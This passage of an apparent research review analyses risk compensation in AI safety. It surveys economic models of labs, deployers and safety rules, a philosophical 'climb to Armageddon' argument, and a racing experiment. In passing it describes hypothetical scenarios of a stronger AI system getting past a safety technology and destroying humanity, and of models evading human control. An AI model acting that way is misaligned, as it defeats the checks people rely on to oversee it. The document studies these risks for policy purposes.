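In an online exchange about an economic model of risk compensation in AI, a commenter accepted that compensation could be a serious problem if developers were holding back a great deal for safety's sake. But the commenter didn't think they were, and thought it plausible that they never would, in which case safety work straightforwardly reduces risk. The model's author agreed that developers weren't holding back much at the time, when even the best systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, but thought that this could well change. A later system might bring enormous benefits if it worked and a catastrophe if it failed. Its developer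 would have good reason to hold back, and so would have more to gain from a safeguard that made going ahead seem acceptable.

The commenter also argued that safety work could prevent a reckless release even if compensation is strong. If most developers are holding back, the greatest danger comes from whichever one thinks the risk is lowest, since it is likely to release first. Much safety work helps developers reach similar views about how large the risks are. This argument would be wrong if labs saw the same test results and still disagreed widely about what was safe to release.

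Competition makes it plausible that AI companies would show no more restraint without partial safeguards. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Companies also don't pay for much of the harm they cause others, and governments that regard AI as strategically important may hesitate to slow their own industry. These pressures would limit structural safety work even if filters didn't exist.

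But the objection applies only to risk compensation. The remaining 7 percent offset in the example came from neglecting structural work, which a lab can do whether it moves quickly or slowly.

The objection also fits awkwardly with the argument for testing. If labs slow down or spend more on safety in response to alarming results, they could do the opposite in response to reassuring ones. If they ignore danger, they won't compensate for a safeguard, but they won't respond to a bad test either. A defender of partial safeguards can reply that labs respond more strongly to bad news than to good news, or that safety findings affect budgets but not release dates. Either could be true, but each needs its own evidence.

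### Restraint in 2026

Two events in 2026 make it harder to claim that AI companies show no restraint. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in the spring, and in August OpenAI said that it had temporarily slowed scaling, including a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI's response to its security problems suggests that at least one leading company slows down when it believes its safeguards are inadequate. That is some evidence against a skeptic's guess, in another online debate, that companies would push ahead almost as fast as before if all work on building safe AI stopped.

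The restraint was limited, however. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing or restricting some work but that neither was stopping. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September, AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow down on their own and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. The no-restraint objection may therefore still apply to companies that have held nothing back, and it remains partly true of those that have shown some restraint.

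Better monitoring that replaces a two-week pause can save about two weeks of training, but a filter can have a much larger effect if it permits the release of a powerful model that would otherwise be withheld from the public indefinitely. One could find out which labs the objection still fits by checking whether their release dates and training schedules change when a safeguard passes or fails its tests, which they wouldn't at a lab with no restraint.

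Anthropic's explanation for not pausing training as OpenAI did suggests that safeguards affect such decisions. According to Axios, the company said its guardrails prevent the misaligned behavior that might require a pause. If that is correct, continuing to train may have been reasonable. The explanation also implies that Anthropic might have had to stop if its guardrails had been weaker.

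## When a developer would turn added safety into more risk

The online exchange about restraint concerned a model that the economist Philip Trammell published in 2024. Trammell asked when safety work would lead a developer that understood its risks perfectly to take so many more risks that a catastrophe became more likely. In his model this happens quite easily, as long as the developer was holding back to begin with.

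### One lab, one choice

The model has a single lab. People outside it first do some amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is or how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

exp(−C/S)

where exp means the number e (about 2.72) raised to the power in brackets. Survival is certain if C is 0. More capability lowers the probability and more safety work raises it, but only the ratio of the two matters. If S doubles and the lab then doubles C, the risk is exactly what it was.

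Trammell sets the value of a catastrophe to the lab at 0 and the value of survival at C + k. He measures C by its benefit, so one more unit of C is whatever improvement is worth one more unit to the lab. The constant k is the value of life without the system, compared with catastrophe. The lab therefore maximizes

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab increases C until the two rates are equal, which gives C = S − k, or chooses C = 0 if S is smaller than k. Substituting C = S − k into the first formula gives a survival probability of exp(−1 + k/S). Whether this rises or falls with S depends on k.

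If k is 0, the people at the lab think life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe. They choose C = S, and survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work anyone does, an offset of 100 percent. If k is negative, they think life without AI is worse than the catastrophe. They are already taking big risks and have less room to take more, so safety work helps. With k = −1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 22 to 29 percent. Trammell thinks k is usually positive, because most people would rather go without the system than suffer the catastrophe. In that case, once S exceeds k, more safety work makes the catastrophe more likely.

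When k is 1 and S is 2, the lab chooses a C of 1 and survival is 61 percent. When S rises to 4, the lab chooses a C of 3 and survival falls to 47 percent. If the lab had left C at 1, the extra safety work would have raised survival to 78 percent, so the offset is about 178 percent. Doubling S makes the lab want to double C + k from 2 to 4, and because k is fixed, C has to triple.

The lab's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so it isn't making a mistake, and anyone who shared its values would approve. The safety work has backfired only for people who care more about survival, or less about the benefits of AI, than the lab does.

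### Why large improvements still help

In reality C can't grow without limit, since even a lab with no safety concerns would eventually gain nothing by raising it further. Suppose this happens at C = 3.

| Safety work, S | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
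| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |

With the limit, the chance of survival falls as safety work increases until the lab reaches the limit. It then rises, because the lab no longer offsets the extra safety by taking more risk. A lab that starts at S = 2 would need three times as much safety work to get back to 61 percent. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be very few crashes. Early improvements made flying common enough for many people to die, and later ones made each flight much safer without making pilots reckless, because they gain so little from reckless flying. He expects compensation to be stronger in NASCAR, where a little more speed can win a race.

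The no-restraint objection concerns a lab at the limit. A regulator could also impose a limit. If the regulator held C at 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 would raise survival from 61 to 78 percent, as one would naively expect.

The results also assume that safety work helps at every level of capability, but much of it doesn't. Suppose S is 2 and someone invents a filter that works as well as doubling S, but only for systems with a C of 1 or less. A lab that knows this will keep C at 1, because the filter wouldn't protect a stronger system, and its probability of survival will rise to 78 percent. A lab that mistakenly thinks the filter also works for stronger systems will choose a C of 3, where the true probability of survival is 22 percent.

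Even when a lab overrates its safeguards, improving them can still lower its survival probability. A lab that always believed S to be twice its true value would choose a C of 3 when S was 2, and 7 when S was 4. Its survival probability would fall from 22 to 17 percent, and would be lower than a well-informed lab's in both cases. If C were limited to 3, however, the overconfident lab would already be at the limit when S was 2, so doubling S would raise its survival probability from 22 to 47 percent. Safety work therefore does more good at a lab that is already reckless than at a careful one.

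Trammell left the lab's own safety work out of his model to study risk compensation separately from crowding out. The model can therefore show a safeguard leading to a bolder release, but not a safeguard displacing the lab's other safety work.

### The doomed climber

Trammell's lab has some chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by contrast, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) assume that a serious failure is coming whatever anyone does. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip but won't get her to the top. Giving it to her is a bad idea because she will still fall, but from higher up.

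They think AI safety measures may be like the chalk. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at the first failure, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
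4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilizing surgical instruments or locking the front door, because neither lets the danger grow. The philosophers present the argument as a puzzle rather than a settled case against safety work, and they ask people who reject the conclusion to say which premise is wrong.

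Suppose a failure without safeguards is certain and would kill 10,000 people. Safeguards might prevent it completely, but if they didn't, they would postpone it until AI was powerful enough to kill 100,000. The safeguards would reduce expected deaths if they cut the chance of failure to below 10 percent.

Cappelen and colleagues call this reply optimism, and doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, rules or hardware. As the possible damage grows, safeguards have to come closer to perfection, which is much harder than causing damage. Powerful AI could help with safety too, but even if safety were usually ahead, a brief lapse would be enough for disaster. These worries are reasonable for systems whose power grows without limit over a very long time, but they are much weaker reasons to think that a particular filter, used for the next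 two years, will do more harm than good.

Another reply is to reduce the harm a failure causes. The philosophers don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI has released, unless they encourage faster development. They also accept that their argument becomes uncertain when a measure both prevents failures and makes them less harmful. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. Many AI safeguards also do both, such as sandboxing, which prevents some accidents and limits the damage from the rest.

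The second premise has its own problem, which the paper illustrates with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack will then be fifteen times as deadly. The total harm matters, not the size of the first disaster. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI disasters may not be independent, just as the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

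*AI Survival Stories*, a later paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Without the disaster that would have led to a ban, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. This is the closest the philosophical argument comes to displacement, since an enforced ban is a power to stop development and the safeguard is why no ban is enacted.

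The authors accept that this doesn't justify letting any particular accident happen. Preventing one may barely affect the chance of a ban, and it saves the people who would have died. They suggest that campaigners use accidents and near accidents to argue for bans. A safeguard that leaves a public record of what it stopped could give campaigners near accidents to cite without any deaths. The earlier test of Llama 3.1, in which guardrails blocked half of the attempted violations, produced such a record. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the scenario's assumption that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, arguing that the later paper gives too little reason to expect this.

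In reply to Cappelen and colleagues, one LessWrong reader pointed out that many safety advocates mainly want to pause AI development, which is more like telling the climber to come down than giving her chalk. Another found the argument worrying but added that people were rushing ahead even without alignment methods that looked promising, so perhaps nobody was waiting for better safety methods before going further.

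The first of these shows that the argument doesn't simply favor structural safety work over partial safeguards. The argument doesn't count against the authority to halt a release, but it does count against alignment research that works up to some level of power and then fails, however deep that research goes.

### When rivals can use the same safety

Trammell's lab also has no competitors. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore what happens when several companies compete. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with the political scientist Robert Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

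In the model, each company faces a curve showing the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets a company build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. A company that doesn't do this may lose to a rival, so competition can eliminate the whole safety gain.

Added safety can even raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Such a rise requires a particular formula for who wins the race and a safety improvement that works at all levels of performance. Trammell's model makes the second assumption, which is partly why the lab in his model overcompensates so readily.

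The app has its own version of the limit on C, a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be at that limit. If so, a safety improvement always reduces risk unless it also helps researchers raise the limit. Companies that are holding back on performance may need a very large safety improvement before total safety rises at all.

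Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each company decide how much computing power to spend on safety and how much on performance. Performance is

p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

and the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster are

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ p^θ

so odds of 4 mean an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of spending pays off. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves.

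Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a company's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the odds fall from 4 to about 2.8, which lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 74 percent. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 83 percent. Jensen and colleagues find that when competitors are identical, cheaper computing power makes the world less safe whenever θ is greater than α/β. Safety can therefore decline while safety budgets grow, which is a good reason not to judge labs by their budgets alone.

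A company that believes A is high thinks safety is cheap and that it needs to buy less of it. A few impressive results from a filter could plausibly cause this overconfidence and so crowd out safety investment. In the model, subsidizing a company that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually makes the world safer. If the company is only somewhat more worried, the subsidy often makes the world less safe, because it can bring the competitors closer together and intensify the race.

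The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which each company devotes a larger share of its resources to speed when it has more competitors. But if one company can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals in the model slow down too.

### Faster safety research and slower racing

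Most of these results are discouraging for safety work, but a newer model gives a more hopeful one. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

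The firms can both race, or they can both pace themselves by advancing along the threshold at speed g. Either outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its behavior alone. Whether that holds depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes when the firms are above the threshold. In the simplest version, the hazard is the same however far above the threshold the firms are.

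- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. Racing together makes both firms' profits grow faster than pacing together, and the extra growth is worth more than the risk.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while, because the safety is worth more than the lead it gives up.
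- Between these values, both are equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, except at the exact lower boundary where they are indifferent, but each will race if it expects the other to.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. In an example with α = 2 and β = 1, the hazard is 0.3, or about a 26 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.3 |
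|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

When safety advances at nine-tenths of full speed, a firm that races past the threshold gains almost nothing and exposes itself to a disaster. But if the hazard instead starts at zero and grows with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

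A higher hazard also favors pacing, so a partial safeguard that lowers the hazard could lead firms to race. The model contains no filters, but one could represent a filter as something that halves the hazard above the threshold without moving the threshold. With g at 0.8, that would reduce the hazard from 0.3 to 0.15, which is below the lower cutoff. Firms that had been pacing would then start racing and take on a risk they had been avoiding entirely, while firms that were already racing would have their risk halved. Work that moves the threshold faster does not have this drawback in the model.

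However, some visible measures could support pacing. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms can hide their newest systems until release, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the rival notices soon enough. The economists suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten this delay. Even an evaluator with no power to stop anything might therefore help a company slow down, by assuring it that its rival has slowed down too.

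*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule on research effort would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4 percent. Requiring every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of the assumed 5 percent, would reduce it only to about 54 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are illustrations, not estimates. The comparison still suggests that more safety work can help a great deal but is not a substitute for going slower.

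Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord could lower risk by increasing safety effort, but it wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from getting ahead.

### Why the models disagree

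The lab in Trammell's model and the pacing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's both respond to added safety by building more powerful systems. This adds risk in Trammell's model, where any capability above zero is somewhat dangerous, but not in Fudenberg and Koh's, where any capability up to a threshold is perfectly safe. Real AI systems probably have no such threshold. A lab can get closer to one by testing a system thoroughly and releasing only what its safeguards can handle, but this depends heavily on how good the tests are.

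The models also differ in what a company expects from its rivals. In Trammell's model, the lab has no rivals to worry about, while a company in the web app has to use a safety improvement before others do. Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch each other and respond over time, so a firm that slows down can persuade a rival to do the same. Competition can therefore support restraint in their model, though it mostly undermines restraint in the others.

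The models are less useful for studying displacement. None of them includes both filters and alignment research, so none can show a filter taking money from alignment research. Trammell's safety work comes from outsiders, the threshold advances by itself, and Gan holds safety effort fixed unless a rule changes it. Jensen and colleagues let companies spend less on safety, but their model includes only one kind of safety.

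### People in an artificial race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) partly tests whether people behave this way, using 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company developing a technology in competition with one other participant. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

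Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. A player earned 2.4 for choosing it against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while choosing Safe earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the two shared if they tied.

A player who won or tied could lose all their earnings in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 90 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds would face a 45 percent risk.

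The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They had also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, and it didn't. They added the 10 percent group later.

The opponent's behavior did predict Unsafe choices. In the fullest analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the researchers left out first-round choices.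 For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again were slightly higher when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that these associations don't isolate cause and effect.

The comparison between the 60 and 90 percent groups is the closest thing here to a test of risk compensation. People didn't choose Unsafe development noticeably more often when it was less dangerous, as a partial safeguard might make it. That is mild evidence against strong compensation, though there may have been a difference that the experiment didn't detect. Each pair played under a single maximum, so nobody saw the danger fall during a race. Everyone also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Unlike the catastrophes in most of the models,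 which hurt everyone, the setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

Players also had no option to invest in safety research. A closer test of displacement would let them pay each round for slow work that made later rounds safer, then give half of the pairs a cheap filter partway through. If those pairs then paid for less of the slow work than the others, the filter would have displaced some of it.

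## When safeguards at deployers let model developers do less

The models so far assume that one firm both builds an AI system and puts it on the market, but many AI products involve two. A *developer*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds a general-purpose model, and a *deployer* adapts it and offers it to users. A company that sells software for summarizing doctors' notes would probably start from a developer's model, then add its own clinical testing, human review and error monitoring. If the developer expects the deployer to add these safeguards, the developer may do less safety work itself.

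*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety rule for deployers can lead model developers to do less about safety, and can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule. Yildirim (2026) covered the work in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* when the journal PNAS published it in July 2026. That headline is broader than the result, because in the model some weak rules change nothing and a rule for the developer alone never lowers safety.

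### A rule that looks like a formality

The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or *floor*, for the developer's model, the deployer's finished product, or both.
2. The developer decides how much safety to build into the model.
3. The deployer adds more safety or leaves the model as it is. Either firm can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing.
4. The product earns revenue, which the firms share.

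The full model also lets the firms invest in performance, but a version with safety alone is enough to show the problem. Let *x* be the safety that the developer adds and *y* the safety that the deployer adds, so the finished product has *x* + *y*. Suppose the product earns 4 for each unit of safety, the firms split this equally, and their costs are *x*² and *y*². Their payoffs are

developer: 2(*x* + *y*) − *x*²

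deployer: 2(*x* + *y*) − *y*²

Each extra bit of safety costs a firm more than the last. Without rules, each firm stops adding safety at 1, where a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. The product then has a safety level of 2, and each firm earns 3.

Suppose the regulator requires deployers to sell only products with a safety level of at least 1.6, which the product already exceeds. If the developer now adds nothing, the deployer has to supply all 1.6 itself or leave the market. Its half of the revenue is 3.2 and the work costs 2.56, which leaves a payoff of 0.64. That is much less than 3 but more than it would get by leaving, so the deployer complies. The developer also receives 3.2 and has no costs, so it earns more than before. Safety falls from 2 to 1.6 because the developer has withdrawn 1 and the deployer has added only 0.6.

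Before the rule existed, the developer could have added nothing, but the deployer would then have added only 1, and the developer would have earned 2. The rule makes adding nothing profitable by guaranteeing that someone else will bring the product up to 1.6.

The rule reduces safety even though the two firms' combined spending on it rises from 2 to 2.56, because the deployer now does all the work, including the expensive last part. An inspector who looked only at the deployer would think the rule was working well, since the deployer's own spending rises from 1 to 2.56.

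The damage is limited to a fairly narrow range of floors, between 1.5 and 2, where the developer withdraws completely and the product only just meets the floor. Below 1.5, the developer would earn less than 3 by withdrawing, so nothing changes. Above 2, the rule makes the product safer than it was without regulation, although the deployer pays for most of the improvement. Above 8, neither firm could make money and the product would disappear. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer defines a weak rule as one that requires no more safety than the firms would have reached without it.

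### Adding a floor for the developer

A second floor, on the safety of the model that the developer hands over, can solve the problem by preventing the developer from withdrawing its safety investment. In this example, the deployer always voluntarily adds at least 1 to the product's safety. If the developer must also add at least 1, the product's safety can't fall below 2, whatever the rule for deployers requires.

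A somewhat lower floor for the developer can also work, if it is above about 0.45. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1.6 for the product, a developer that did the minimum would earn 2.95, so it goes back to adding 1 and earning 3. With a developer floor of 0.3, it does the minimum because that earns 3.11, and the product stays at 1.6.

| Floor for developer | Floor for finished product | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
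|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.11 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 3 | 0.55 | 2.45 | 3 | 5.70 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

A law that covers both kinds of company can therefore still backfire if it requires too little of model developers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has separate requirements for providers of general-purpose models and for companies that build applications on them. Whether this protects against backfiring depends on how much the Act requires of model providers beyond what they would do anyway. Laufer cautions that the paper's model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law.

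Well-chosen floors can make the product safer and both firms richer. If the developer has to add 2 units of safety and the finished product has to reach 4, each firm adds 2 and earns 4. The firms couldn't achieve this with an informal promise. Once the developer had added its 2, the deployer could earn 5 by adding only 1, and the developer would earn 2. A developer that expected this wouldn't add 2. Regulation makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

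But a developer that asks for regulation may not want the rules to apply to itself. With a floor of 3 on the finished product and none on the model, the developer in the table earns 5.70, more than under any of the two-sided rules above, and the deployer earns nothing. A company's support for AI regulation is therefore weak evidence that it would accept binding duties of its own.

A weak rule for deployers could still be worth passing if it led to a stronger one, but Dickens found no clear evidence on whether modest rules help or hinder stricter ones.

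### How much depends on the example

In the example, each firm gets a fixed half of the revenue. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the firms bargain over their shares after they learn the rule and before they invest. A June 2025 revision starts from equal shares and uses bargaining to check the result. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games with different rules and shares, and found that some weak rules still backfired under each of three ways of bargaining.

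Bargaining can reduce the problem, however. Suppose the firms in the example choose the revenue split that gives them the highest combined profit. With a floor of 1.6, they would give the deployer slightly more than 60 percent. The developer would then no longer gain by withdrawing, and the product's safety would stay at 2. With a floor of 1.96, they would instead give the developer about 88 percent. Each firm would then add 0.98, and safety would fall by only 2 percent. The large drop in the example happens only if the firms can't or won't renegotiate when the law changes.

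If the revenue shares are fixed, the range of harmful floors depends on who gets the larger share. Only floors between 1.75 and 2 are harmful when the deployer keeps three-quarters of the revenue, but the range starts at about 1.26 when the developer keeps that much. A powerful developer that takes most of the revenue therefore has more scope to leave safety work to others.

For the safety-only game, Laufer and colleagues prove that under every fixed split that gives both firms something, some weak rule for deployers backfires. They later extended the proof to games that include performance, provided that costs have the same general shape and both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. If the market rewarded only performance, the firms would add no safety, so a rule couldn't make them add less. This resembles the no-restraint objection to risk compensation,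 since a developer that does no safety work can't cut back on it.

Most of the analysis assumes one deployer, but popular models have thousands. Under the same formulas, a safety rule for deployers can also lead a developer with many customers to do less. With ten identical deployers, each paying the developer 2 per unit of safety, the developer would add 10 without rules and every product would reach 11. If a rule required 6.5 from each deployer, the developer would cut its contribution to about 2.9, just enough to keep the deployers in business, and every product would fall to 6.5. Having ten customers gives the developer more reason to invest in safety, because all ten pay for each improvement, but it also means the developer saves much more by cutting back. This calculation omits competition among the deployers, which Laufer and colleagues leave for later research.

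The game also counts a unit of safety as the same whether it comes from a developer's alignment research or a deployer's output filter. It therefore shows safety work moving from one company to another, not structural work giving way to partial safeguards. In practice, the first shift would often involve the second. A deployer can filter a model's answers and have people check them, but as Laufer points out, it can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model. Deployers in the game also can't make a model less safe, although real ones sometimes do, because adapting a model for a new task can weaken its safety training.

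### Guardrails without a guarantee

In this game, a deployer's safeguards displace the developer's safety work only if a rule requires a certain result. Suppose there is no regulation and better software halves the deployer's costs. The deployer now adds 2 units of safety instead of 1, but the developer still adds 1 because its half of the revenue from its own work hasn't changed. The product's safety rises from 2 to 3, and the offset is zero.

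The developer can therefore do less because of the guarantee. A contract in which the deployer promised a certain level of safety could have the same effect as a law. But this result depends on the assumption that customers pay the same amount for each improvement in safety, however safe the product already is. If they pay less for each further improvement, good guardrails at the deployer would make the developer's safety work less profitable and could displace some of it even without any rule.

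### When deployers pay for safer models

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a similar market and finds no backfiring. One developer sells access to its model to several competing deployers. The model cuts their production costs but sometimes causes accidents. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The deployers bear all the resulting fines and loss of reputation, but the developer still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

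The developer invests first, then bargains with each deployer over the price. The deployers decide how much safety work to add and finally compete for customers. Safety work here means collecting data and training the model on it. Each deployer has a target, *T*, at which more safety work would cost more than the accidents it prevented. If the developer trains on *n* units of data, the deployer adds

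*T* − *n*^ρ, or nothing if the developer has already reached the target

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the developer's general training carries over to the deployer's particular task.

Suppose *T* is 10 and ρ is 0.5. If the developer uses 16 units of data, they are worth 4 to the deployer, which adds 6. If the developer uses 64 units, they are worth 8 and the deployer adds 2, so the product is no safer than before. The developer's extra work makes the product safer only once it uses more than 100 units, and by then the deployer is doing nothing. This is crowding out in the opposite direction, since the developer's safety work replaces the deployer's.

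A rule that requires deployers to do less than *T* has no effect, because they already do that much. A stricter rule makes them do more, and Tsoy proves that it never reduces the developer's investment. Strict rules can still do economic harm by making the model unprofitable to use or sell.

The two models disagree partly because the firms settle the price at different times. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the firms fix their revenue shares before either invests, so a developer that then cuts its safety work keeps its share and leaves the deployer with the whole cost. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate after the developer has invested, so a developer that leaves more work for its customers has a less valuable AI model to sell. A long contract signed before the next AI model exists is closer to the game by Laufer and colleagues, and a deployer choosing among finished AI models is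 closer to Tsoy's model.

The two models also differ in what a deployer does without a rule. In the first game, it adds the same amount whatever the developer has done, and only a binding floor makes it compensate for what the developer leaves undone. Tsoy's deployers already compensate without a rule, so a weak floor gives the developer nothing new to count on. His developer still has some reason to leave work undone, because it receives only part of the value of its improvements. It may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, even though its customers would collectively be willing to pay for more.

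A developer generally invests more in safety when more deployers use its model, since one improvement benefits all of them. But when the deployers' products become more alike, their profits shrink, and the developer invests less if it charges by the amount of text processed and more if it charges a flat subscription. Competition also pushes deployers to do more safety work than would maximize the industry's profits, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals.

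Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce. This omission matters for displacement. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives better advice, because bad advice costs it money. It has little reason to pay for research into whether the model might one day evade human control, since most of that harm would fall on other people. Customers' demand for safety could support a lot of work on ordinary mistakes and very little of the structural work that critics worry about most.

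### What deployers do in practice

Both papers are theoretical, and neither uses data on how real deployers behave. Some people who build testing tools for deployers share the concern about developers. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a method for checking AI applications for unsafe or unwanted output, but warns that the method "may inadvertently shift the burden of evaluation away from frontier model developers". It says that tests of applications should complement the developers' own tests, not replace them. People rarely point out drawbacks in their own tools, so the warning deserves some weight. But it is a prediction, and the paper doesn't show that any developer has tested less.

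The two models predict different responses from an unregulated deployer when a developer improves its filters. In the safety-only game, the deployer keeps its human review, access limits and testing at the same level. In Tsoy's model, it cuts its own safety work by exactly as much as the filters add, until it does none. The difference matters because deployers' own checks may catch problems that the developer's filters miss. Neither paper offers causal evidence for its prediction.

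A survey could show how many deployers consider their vendor's filters sufficient, but it would be weaker evidence of whether the filters had changed what deployers do. A shop that uses AI to write product descriptions might rely on the vendor's filters and have nobody check the results, while a hospital uses the same filters and has doctors check everything. The shop might skip review because its stakes are lower rather than because of the filters. Better evidence would come from a vendor that gave a new filter to some customers a few months before others. Researchers could then compare how often the two groups had people review the model's answers, how widely they opened access, and how much testing they did before an update.

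Such a study should also measure how good the deployers think the filter is. If a deployer in Tsoy's model cuts its own work because the developer's has improved, the product is no less safe than before. But suppose the target is 10, and the deployer believes the developer's work contributes 8 when it actually contributes 4. The deployer then adds 2 instead of the 6 needed, and the product ends up at 6. The deployer thinks it has reached its target, so it has no reason to do more unless accidents reveal the mistake.

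## What drivers, racers and patients do when protected

Economic models can show when a protection might lead people to take more risks, but not how often this happens or how large the effect is. Researchers have measured the effect for half a century in people who use a protection themselves, mostly drivers. Their estimates range from no extra risk-taking to enough to cancel the protection's whole benefit.

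### Peltzman and the safer car

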